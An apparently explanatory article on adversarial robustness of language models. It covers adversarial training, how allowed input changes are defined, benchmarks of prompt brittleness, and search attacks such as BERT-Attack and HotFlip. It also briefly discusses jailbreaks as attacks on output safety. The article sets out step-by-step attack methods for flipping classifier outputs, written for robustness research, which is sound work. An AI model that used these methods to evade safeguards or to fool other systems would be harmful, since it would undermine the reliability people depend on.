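# Adversarial training of language models against small input changes, and what a search for failures can miss

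## Small input changes and the training meant to resist them

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model less sensitive to input changes that should not matter. A developer searches for altered inputs that cause the model to make mistakes, trains the model on them with the correct answers, and searches again. The method grew out of work on image recognition between 2013 and 2017. Researchers have since applied it to language models, where the changes are typos, swapped synonyms or a few extra tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model processes).

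A sentiment classifier built on a recurrent neural network correctly labelled this sentence from a film review as negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) used a program to replace three words, changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". The same classifier then labelled the sentence positive, though a human reader would still see it as negative.

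The *allowed set* of an input contains all the altered versions that should leave the correct output unchanged, which here are copies of the review with near-synonyms swapped in. A *flip* occurs when an allowed change turns a right output into a wrong one. An *adversarial example* is an altered input, found by search, that causes a flip, and an *attack* is the search procedure. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on synonym swaps, defines a classifier f as robust on an input x with correct label y if f(x′) = y for every x′ in the allowed set.

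Jin and colleagues used human judges to check whether swaps leave the correct output unchanged. The judges' labels for the original and altered sentences agreed in 92% of cases for film reviews and 85% for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. So in some of the counted flips, the model may have been right to change its output.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack produces the intended output, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were counted. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, because a mistake on any other input might come from a lack of ability. Jin and colleagues instead report accuracy before and after the attack. On film reviews, their attack lowered the accuracy of BERT, a language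 model that Google released in 2018, from 86.0% to 11.5%. If the attack changed only reviews that BERT had classified correctly, it succeeded on 74.5 of every 86 of them, a rate of about 87% by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues' method.

### From image classifiers to a training objective

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make a network give a correctly classified picture a wrong label of their choosing, and succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every picture in one set an ostrich after almost invisible changes. They also mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit-reading network. Its test error fell below 1.2%,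 against 1.6% for a network of that size trained with a standard penalty alone. This was a gain in *clean performance*, meaning performance on unaltered inputs, and doesn't show how well the network would have withstood a new attack.

Their search was too slow for routine use in training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method. The loss measures how wrong a model's output is, and its gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, these small changes add up to shift the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels.

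An unprotected digit-recognition network misclassified 89.4% of such images. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network of the same kind with equal weight on clean digits and attacked ones generated anew during training, and its error rate on attacked images fell to 17.9%. Its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and training into one formula:

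$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair (x, y) is an input with its correct output, and 𝔼 is the average over such pairs. Δ is the set of permitted changes and δ is one of them, so x+δ is in the allowed set. L is the loss. The inner step of the formula is the attack, which holds the model fixed and looks for the permitted change that makes the loss on this input as large as possible. The outer step is the training, which then adjusts θ to reduce the loss at the points the attack found.

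Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner step. This method changes the image in many small steps that increase the loss, moving it back inside the allowed set after each one. The trained networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks in their tests.

If the loss in the formula is small even at its true maximum, no allowed change can flip the model's output for that input. But a search may not find the worst δ, so training reduces a loss that may be lower than the true maximum. How much this matters depends on the quality of the search. Mądry and colleagues restarted theirs from 100,000 random points around individual test images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient search gets near the maximum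 on images, though it cannot rule out an isolated higher peak. Even so, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness to small changes of this kind as still largely unsolved in *Position*, a paper on the state of the field.

### Why text is harder

A pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.51, but no word lies one hundredth of the way from "contrived" to "engineered". A gradient still gives a direction that would raise the loss, but a short step in that direction ends at a point that corresponds to no word. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, point out that there is no systematic way to guarantee that an edit to text will increase the loss. Changing a letter or substituting a near-synonym is somewhat ad hoc. A common workaround is to apply the small steps to embeddings, the vectors a model uses to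 represent tokens, instead of changing the words.

Small edits can also change a text's meaning. *Breaking BERT* (2025) gives the example of swapping "expensive" for "cheap" in a customer's message. This changes one word but reverses the sentiment, so a sentiment classifier should change its output. Jin and colleagues describe a subtler case. If a kid with a red hat is running, it follows that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running. A sentiment classifier should ignore the swap of "girl" for "kid", but a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another should not. The set of allowed edits therefore depends on the task as well as the words. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) uses synonym swaps, though it acknowledges that even subtle ones can change meaning, and relies on earlier human evaluations in which the label usually stayed the same. For images, limiting each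 pixel's change to 8/255 is a crude measure of similarity, but a picture of a cat still shows a cat after changes within that limit.

If each of a sentence's m words has n acceptable substitutes, the allowed set contains (n+1)ᵐ versions, since each position can also keep its original word. A 20-word sentence with 8 substitutes per word has 9²⁰ versions, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A computer that checked a million of them per second would need about 385,000 years to check them all.

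Real texts are longer, and even a fairly strict idea of what counts as a harmless change leaves far too many versions to list. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) drew each word's substitutes from its eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors built to keep antonyms apart, and discarded those that were too distant or made the text implausible. The median film review in their data still had 10³¹ permitted versions, and the largest count was 10²⁷¹. The filters had already removed a great many versions, since a 215-word review with eight usable substitutes for every word would have about 10²⁰⁵.

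An attack can therefore try only a sample of the possible changes. On reviews averaging 20 words, the attack by Jin and colleagues queried BERT an average of 166 times per review, which was enough to flip its prediction on most of them. One flip shows that the model can be fooled on that input, provided the change really was harmless. If a search finds no flip, one may still exist, because the search has covered only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. A *blind spot* is a group of inputs on which the model fails and which the developer's search has not found.

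### Keeping the right answer, or never producing a forbidden one

So far, the aim has been for a model to keep its answer when the input changes slightly. Much recent work on language models aims instead for a model that never produces harmful content, whatever the prompt. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) call the first aim "label invariance" and the second "output safety" in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. The typical attack on output safety is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its training to refuse.

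Under label invariance, Δ depends on the input because it includes only changes that leave the right answer the same. Rando and colleagues observe that replacing a cat with a dog is therefore not an interesting attack on an image classifier. But harmful text should never appear, whatever the prompt, so the original prompt doesn't limit what an attacker may write. Role-play, long conversations and strings of gibberish all count as attacks. We can still write down the min-max objective, but there is no agreed limit on what Δ includes, and the loss has to approximate a judgement about harm that nobody has defined formally.

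A useless model can also meet either of the two goals. A spam filter that labels every message spam never changes its output, but its poor accuracy on ordinary mail immediately reveals the problem. A chat model that refuses every request is perfectly safe by the output standard, so a tester has to check separately that it still answers harmless questions.

Some researchers treat the second goal as a case of the first. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the harmful intent stays the same while the wording around it changes. The method trains a model to give the wrapped request the same refusal it gives the bare one. This is a sensible way to build training pairs, and it restores a fixed correct output, but the change to the input is still not small. Putting a request inside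 a fictional scenario changes the input much more than replacing "totally" with "fully".

The studies by Jin, Jia and Altinisik and their colleagues concern label invariance, as do *S-GBT* and two recent studies of large language models. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) attacks models acting as spam, hate-speech and fake-news classifiers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models still answer test questions correctly after typos and rewordings. The work of Hu and colleagues concerns model outputs, as do two papers from 2026. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* proposes a training method against jailbreaks, and *Risk Under Pressure* measures how much computation an attacker needs to obtain an unsafe answer.

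Howe and colleagues study both goals, using six classification tasks and one task in which the model should refuse harmful questions. They report similar behaviour across the two kinds of task, but the refusal results come from one task and one model family, which is weak evidence that a finding about one goal applies to the other. A model that has become harder to jailbreak may still change its answer to an arithmetic question because of a typo.

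### Random changes and searched-for changes

There are also two ways to score a model on the same allowed set. The average case measures the chance that a randomly drawn change causes a flip, while the worst case considers whether any change in the set does. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines one robustness measure as the expected probability that a model keeps its decision under small changes, which is an average. If exactly one of the 1.2 × 10¹⁹ versions of a sentence caused a flip, the average over all versions would be indistinguishable in practice from a perfect score, but an attacker who found that version would still succeed.

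The first experiments already showed a large gap between the effects of deliberately chosen changes and random noise. Szegedy and colleagues searched for changes that would cause errors, and those they found made a small network misread every digit, with an average size of 0.058 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same network. When they added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got about half of them right.

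Training on random changes gives a network little protection against attack. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on randomly altered digits. These misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked images, about as many as a network with no protection. Random noise has no preferred direction, so its small effects on the output mostly cancel out, and few of the training examples are hard.

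In text, too, random changes do less harm than targeted ones. Jin and colleagues reran their attack, but picked the words to replace at random instead of ranking them by their influence on the output. With the same share of words changed, BERT's accuracy on film reviews was 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The weaker version still searched for a damaging substitute for each word, so purely random swaps would probably do even less harm.

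The contrast looks starker with larger models. Sultana and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3-70B. An earlier attack using unguided typos, synonyms and paraphrases flipped at most 1.15% of the inputs that the models had classified correctly. Their own attacks, in which a language model rewrites the text and adjusts to feedback from each attempt, flipped between 25% and 100%, depending on the task and the model. Better searching explains only part of that difference, because the guided attacks could also rewrite the text far more freely. When one of them was run with Llama-3-70B, many of its successful rewrites kept only fragments of the original message.

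The average case still matters. People mistype questions without meaning to attack the model, and Romanou and colleagues found that typos and spacing errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025, by several points on multiple-choice tests. The boundary between the average case and the worst case is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. One attack used by Howe and colleagues appends ten random tokens to the input and redraws them until the model errs, up to a limit of 1,280 draws. Although each draw is random, repeating them until one causes an error is a form of search.

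### The loop

Adversarial training on text comes down to four steps, and the two in the middle repeat.

1. **Define.** The developer decides which edits count as harmless for the task at hand. A mistake here spreads to everything after it: if "cheap" may stand in for "expensive", the training data will mark correct outputs as errors.
2. **Search.** An attack runs against the current model and collects the altered inputs that cause flips.
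3. **Retrain.** The model trains on those inputs, paired with the right outputs and mixed with unaltered data. Howe and colleagues add 200 newly attacked examples to a pool in each round and draw a training set of 1,000 from the pool and the clean data together. Then the search starts again, because the updated model may fail in different places.
4. **Test.** The developer measures the attack success rate on fresh inputs, and checks clean performance as well. At least one of the attacks should be a *held-out attack*, which played no part in training. Otherwise a low success rate may mean only that the model has learned to resist one particular way of searching.

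## Choosing the allowed changes and measuring how often they flip current models

Before a tester can count flips, someone has to turn "changes that should not matter" into a rule that a program can apply. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, write the rule as a list of yes-or-no conditions, C₁ to Cₙ, each of which compares the altered text x′ with the original x. The allowed set is then

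$$A(x)=\{\,x' : C_i(x,x')\ \text{holds for every } i\,\}$$

The conditions on allowed changes may require the altered text to keep the original's meaning, stay grammatical, keep most of the original's characters, or show no signs of tampering. The choice depends on the setting. Someone who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but the changes in a pirated PDF can be obvious because its readers already know it was altered and don't care. For adversarial training, the essential condition is that the correct output stays the same. The other conditions keep the changes realistic, or serve as substitutes when nobody can directly check whether the correct output has stayed the same.

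The table below gives a working rule for each common kind of edit. The typing errors come from *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the paraphrase rule comes from *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026).

| Kind of change | A rule that a program can apply | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Character edits | In 10% of words, replace one letter with its keyboard neighbour ("expkains") or swap two adjacent letters ("meltde") | Zhu and colleagues |
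| Synonyms | Replace a word only with entries from a fixed list of near neighbours | Jia and colleagues |
| Spacing | After each character, with probability 0.1, insert one to ten spaces | Romanou and colleagues |
| Padding | Add five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt | Romanou and colleagues |
| Paraphrase | Have a language model replace exactly k words with equivalents, and retry if the count is wrong | *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* |
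| Added tokens | Append ten tokens of any kind | Howe and colleagues |

These rules restrict the form of an edit but don't guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. For example, a paraphrase that replaces "rise" with "fall" could satisfy a limit on the number of changed words.

### Does the right answer survive the edit?

Suppose a classifier sorts passages into Modern English and Early Modern English. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but can change its correct label. A tester who assumed that synonyms never change the correct label would record the classifier's new, correct output as a flip.

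Even a careful definition of synonymy doesn't remove this problem. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) limits its edits to synonym swaps and sentence restructurings that preserve truth conditions, meaning the new sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the old one. This standard is sensible for most question answering, but it would also allow "wherefore".

Published attacks have made much cruder mistakes. The synonym attack by Jin and colleagues changed a review that praised a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into one describing a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, which the attack counted as a success. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the attack's edits preserved meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4. They also criticise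 earlier studies for asking only how "similar" two texts were, since readers may call two sentences similar when they differ by a few words, even if those words change the meaning.

Morris and colleagues then kept the search method but tightened its similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the excluded flips may still have been real failures, because an edit can spoil the grammar of a hostile review and leave it just as hostile. Jin and colleagues' own judges mostly gave the original and altered reviews the same label. But a reported success rate depends heavily on how strictly testers check the edits.

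Synonym attacks can change a sentence's meaning partly because of how they choose substitutes. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that four widely used substitution methods produced a large fraction of invalid replacements. Methods that draw on WordNet, a database of synonyms, ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses, so they can replace "fine" with "penalty" in "a fine performance". Other attacks use a language model to find words that fit the gap, but "great" and "awful" fit equally well in "the film was ___". In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), human raters tended to disagree that the new words preserved meaning, for every attack in the study.

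It also matters which edits the tester checks. *Double Perturbation* (2021) searched for sentences, close to ordinary ones, on which a single synonym swap changes a model's prediction. Annotators gave the same sentiment label before and after the swap for 85% of the ordinary sentences, but for only 71% of the sentences the search found. A search for changed outputs tends to pick edits that change the correct answer, because a good model changes its prediction on those. So a check on randomly chosen edits can look reassuring even when the edits that end up in the training data change the correct answer noticeably more often.

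Human checkers are slow and expensive, so many testers now use a language model as the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two wordings of the judge's own instructions led to different majority verdicts on several of ten questions. The sample was tiny, and the judge evaluated answers rather than checking edits, but a tester could easily repeat the experiment before relying on a judge.

### Marking the answers

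A flip can also be a scoring error. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions under 12 wordings of the instructions. One common method scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without reading what it writes. Under that method, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% on a set of school science questions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model read the written answers, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

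Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models, but their human check supports a weaker conclusion. Annotators marked answers to 300 questions under all 12 wordings. Their verdict stayed the same for 73% of the questions, while for the other 27% at least one wording changed whether the answer was marked correct. These individual flips matter more for adversarial training than average accuracy, which can stay almost constant when answers flip in both directions.

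### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues, in work led by Meta, applied rules of this kind to existing tests on a large scale. The October 2026 version of their Brittlebench covers six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA), which range from school science to graduate-level questions. It also includes HumanEval, a programming test, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

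The changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, deleted function words such as "of", stray spaces, and merged or split words. Padding adds characters at both ends of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase, or an explanatory paraphrase. Paraphrasing rewords the question itself. For each group, the table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls under the most damaging change, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

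| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline figure of about 21% comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt cut its accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. When the prompt also included worked examples, accuracy with the same padding was 10.7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The scoring program accepts only answers inside a special tag, so the model was probably often failing to use the required format. That failure matters to anyone who needs the format, but it is different from getting the science wrong.

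Romanou and colleagues count an edit as harmless if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. For this reason, they barred typos from equations. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 altered questions, 100 for each combination of benchmark and edit type, using the four riskiest types: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. It flagged only five edits for damaging crucial information, so 99.8% passed. Splitting the phrase "greater than", for example, can cause such damage by changing the logic of a question.

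That figure may be too favorable. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels agreed with the judge's in 94% of cases. If the judge objected as rarely in that sample as it did overall, most of the remaining 6% must be edits that the experts considered harmful and the judge accepted. Even so, bad edits can't explain the whole drop, because Claude Opus 4.5 lost its 6.5 points to runs of extra spaces, which leave every word of the question unchanged.

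GPT-5's 9.3-point drop came from typos. The default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, so the altered question is badly mangled. The result therefore measures how well a model copes with very careless typing. A much lighter edit might have flipped some of the same answers or none.

On the programming test, word-level changes made the open models' scores fall almost to zero, because the models copied split words into their code and it no longer ran. A single kind of change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

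### Hard questions and fragile answers

A model may get an altered question wrong because it gets every version of that question wrong or because its answer depends on the wording. Brittlebench separates these two causes by splitting the variance of the results. For example, a model might answer four versions of each of four questions, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

| Question | Original | Paraphrased | Extra spaces | Typos | Share right | Variance within the question |
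|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For results that are only ever 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of ones. Half of all 16 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It divides exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\bar Y_i\big)}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Mean}_i\big(\mathrm{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

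Yᵢⱼ is the result for version j of question i, and Ȳᵢ is the share of versions of question i that the model gets right. The shares 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a variance of 0.125, and the average variance within a question is also 0.125. Prompt sensitivity therefore accounts for half of the total variance, which Romanou and colleagues call a brittleness score of 50%. In this example, the model has the same accuracy on the paraphrased and the spaced-out versions but fails on different questions, so comparing column averages would miss those flips.

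Most of the open models had a brittleness score of around 50%, and the two commercial models scored above 25%. The score is a share of the variance and does not count flips. If the model in the example had answered 15 of the 16 versions correctly, its total variance would be about 0.059 and the variance within questions about 0.047, so its brittleness score would be 80% after only one failure. Romanou and colleagues report a related pattern on MMLU and GPQA, where prompt sensitivity accounts for over half of the variance. They attribute it to many models already doing about equally well on the content.

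Romanou and colleagues also ran each model only once on each version, so they treat the prompt-sensitivity part as an upper bound. Some models answer an identical prompt differently from run to run, and the calculation can't separate those changes from the ones the edit caused.

### Newer models and more reasoning

Reasoning does not seem to eliminate the accuracy loss from small input changes. Brittlebench ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Zhu and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.4 with much lighter damage, one mistyped letter in 10% of the words. Average accuracy over four reasoning benchmarks fell by 9.3 points with reasoning switched off and by 14.7 points with high reasoning effort. Romanou and colleagues found a small benefit when they had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, which reduced the average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4.

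In the same experiments, the number of added characters poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, solved 84.5% of the original arithmetic problems and 84.0% after Zhu and colleagues inserted filler such as "um" and "you know". It solved 70.6% with keyboard typos and 56.9% with swapped letters. They attribute this to typos breaking familiar words into rare tokens, whereas filler words leave the other tokens intact. A tester who limited only the length of an edit would therefore treat changes with very different effects as equivalent.

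Some of these losses may again be the tester's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers dominate the failures on the arithmetic problems. If a typo turns 12 apples into 13, the correct answer changes too, and a model that solves the problem as written is marked wrong. Brittlebench avoids many of these mistakes by banning edits to mathematical expressions.

### Humanity's First Exam

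The most recent evidence on the strongest models comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test with a different design. Its questions are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants. More than half of the prompts include an image.

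The researchers deliberately selected for failures. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they filtered the variants similarly, using seven models. They also required that at least three of four people solve the original. The scores can therefore show whether a model that can do an easy task does it every time, but not how often models fail on everyday questions.

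Each of 18 models answered each prompt six times. The single-try score is the average share of right answers. The strictest score is the probability that four tries on each of the four prompts in a family, 16 in all, are all correct. If a model gets c of its six tries on a prompt right, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

and the family's score is the product over its four prompts. One wrong answer is costly under this rule. A model with five right answers out of six on one prompt and perfect results on the other three has a single-try score of 23/24, or about 96%, but its family score is 5/15, or 33%.

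OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the family score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%, and the weakest of the 18 models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 68.7% and 18.6%. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed on all six tries. The rest came from prompts it sometimes got right, and a tester who ran each prompt only once could easily mistake that inconsistency for sensitivity to wording.

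The variants are looser than the allowed changes in Brittlebench. In one family, the model sees coloured lettering and must name the colour of the second letter of each word. A variant uses a different picture and requires the colour of the third letter. The skill and difficulty stay the same but the right answer changes, so a failure on a variant is not a flip in the strict sense. The test measures consistency across similar tasks.

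### Looking for failures one at a time

Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one prompt in a family only weakly predicts failure on the others, even though the prompts share a skill. Among the 12 best models, the correlation of results within a family was between 0.09 and 0.20, where 0 means that one prompt's result doesn't help predict the others and 1 means that the model passes all four or fails all four. When one of these models failed any prompt in a family, it failed only one of the four in 61% to 85% of cases, depending on the model.

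Different models, however, tend to fail on the same prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models answered that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three variants combined. Something in that picture or question was hard for nearly all of them. An ambiguous prompt could produce the same pattern, although this family had passed a manual check for ambiguity.

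This is a problem for a developer who collects failures one by one. Suppose a model misreads one picture, and the developer adds that picture to the training data with the right answer. The developer will learn little about whether the repair worked by testing the retrained model on the three related prompts, because the model probably got those right before. Three correct answers in a family are also weak evidence about the fourth. A better way to find failures is to test prompts that a rival's model got wrong.

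The failures still follow a broad pattern, since errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. A developer can therefore at least tell which skill to search for failures. Google is also offering the public $50,000 in prizes, in a three-week contest, for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The contest will add to the known failures, but the low correlation within families suggests that many near neighbours of each new one will need separate tests.

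### Fixed changes and the worst change

Brittlebench and Humanity's First Exam both apply a fixed list of changes, whereas an attack searching for the worst case adjusts its changes in response to the model's answers. In Brittlebench's main results, each question receives one random pattern of typos and counts as passed if the model handles that pattern.

Harsher combinations are easy to find without a proper search. When Romanou and colleagues applied two kinds of change one after the other to Qwen3-8B, another small open model, some pairs cut its MMLU accuracy by around 45%, far more than either change alone. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart, and the worst scored 9.4%.

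Suppose one typo pattern in a thousand makes a model answer a certain question incorrectly. A test that draws a single pattern will miss the failure 99.9% of the time. Someone who can draw 5,000 patterns and check the answer after each one will find it more than 99% of the time.

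## Searching for the smallest change that flips an output

Trying random typos until one works makes no use of the failed attempts. Most attacks on text classifiers instead use the model's scores or gradients to choose each new edit. Researchers developed the main methods between 2017 and 2023, and several are still standard tests. The goal is usually a small change, measured by the number of words or characters edited. The ideal is the *minimal perturbation*, the smallest allowed change that alters the model's output.

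For example, a toy classifier might add up a score for each word in a review and label the review positive if the total is above zero.

| Word | Score | Scores of its allowed substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| film | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| superb | +1.5 | +0.9, +0.6 |
| slow | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The unaltered review scores 0.2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.2, and we assume "positive" is the right label. The review has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions, 11 of them altered. The four single swaps give totals of 1.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, so none of them flips the label. Of the five double swaps, only replacing "superb" with its weaker substitute and "slow" with its harsher one flips it, giving 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.1. The minimal perturbation is therefore two edits. Swapping "film" as well gives −0.2, which also flips the label but includes an unnecessary edit.

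### Ranking the words first

BERT-Attack is a two-stage method that needs the model's score for each label but no access to its parameters. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, begin by blanking out each word in turn and recording how far the score for the correct label falls:

$$I(w_i)=o_y(S)-o_y(S_{\setminus w_i})$$

S is the text, S∖wᵢ is the text with word wᵢ blanked out, and o_y is the score for the correct label y. A high I means the model relied heavily on that word. The attack then goes through the words from most to least important. For each word, a separate copy of BERT proposes substitutes that fit the sentence, and the attack tries each one on the target model. If one of them flips the label, the search ends. Otherwise, the attack keeps the substitute that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word. The search is called greedy because it takes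 the best option at each step and never revisits that choice.

On the toy review, blanking out a word removes its score from the total, so the importance values are 1.5 for "superb", 0.2 for "film" and −0.5 for "slow". The search replaces words in that order, lowering the total to 0.3, then 0.2, then −0.2. This flips the output, but it takes three edits when two would be enough. The ranking measures how much each word supports the positive label, not how far a substitute could lower the total.

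Ranking the words in a text of W words takes W model calls, and trying T substitutes for each word takes at most W × T more. The search usually stops much earlier. On film reviews averaging 215 words, Li and colleagues reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using 454 calls per review. TextFooler, the synonym attack by Jin and colleagues, needed 1,134 calls per review. The order in which the attack tried the words also mattered. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's accuracy fell to 7.9% when the attack followed the ranking, compared with 20.2% for a random order and 27.2% when it started with the least important words.

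The attack ranks words only once, on the unaltered text, so it can miss a word that becomes important after others have changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of its substitutes are antonyms or unrelated words.

Researchers still use this rank-and-substitute method to test classifiers. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies BERT-Attack and TextFooler to three language models, and *destroR* (2025) adapts the method to Bangla. *WADBERT* (2026) tests a detector of malicious web requests with BERT-Attack and TextFooler. The detector was less robust against another attack, which ranks words with gradients.

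### Estimating every swap at once

An attacker with access to the model's parameters can avoid most of the trial calls. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to estimate the effect of every possible swap from a single gradient. The model receives each token as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token present and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token a with token b at position i therefore lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If the loss L kept changing at its initial rate during the swap, the total change would be the difference between two gradient entries:

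$$L(x_{i:\,a\to b})-L(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}\;=\;(e_b-e_a)^{\top}\nabla_{e_i}L$$

The last expression gives the same estimate in terms of embeddings, where e_a and e_b are the embeddings of the two tokens. It is large when the step from one embedding to the other points in the direction that increases the loss. The attack picks the position and replacement with the highest estimate. This takes one forward pass, which runs the model on the text, and one backward pass, which calculates the gradient.

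The estimate is exact for the toy classifier because the total is a plain sum. If the loss is minus the total, replacing "superb" with its weaker substitute raises the loss by 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, as the formula predicts. In a neural network, the slope of the loss can change during the swap. Suppose the loss rises by 0.1t + 0.9t² as t goes from 0 (the old token) to 1 (the new one). The initial slope predicts a rise of 0.1, but the full swap raises the loss by 1.0. HotFlip would rank this swap far too low and might never try it.

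To combine several edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the b best altered texts after each edit instead of only the best one. For r edits, it takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes, or 100 of each when b and r are both 10. On a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet, the same search would take about 1.4 million forward passes if it tried every swap directly.

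The attack targeted a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. By changing at most 10% of the characters, it made the classifier assign a wrong label with at least 90% confidence to over 90% of the articles. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a report on the centenary of Soweto, a South African township, switched the label from world news to science and technology. Greedy search did worse than beam search, and random character changes were much less damaging.

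Flipping the output by swapping words was harder. The researchers required each replacement to have a similar embedding to the original word and the same part of speech, among other conditions. They found only 41 cases where swapping one or two words flipped the output, covering 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

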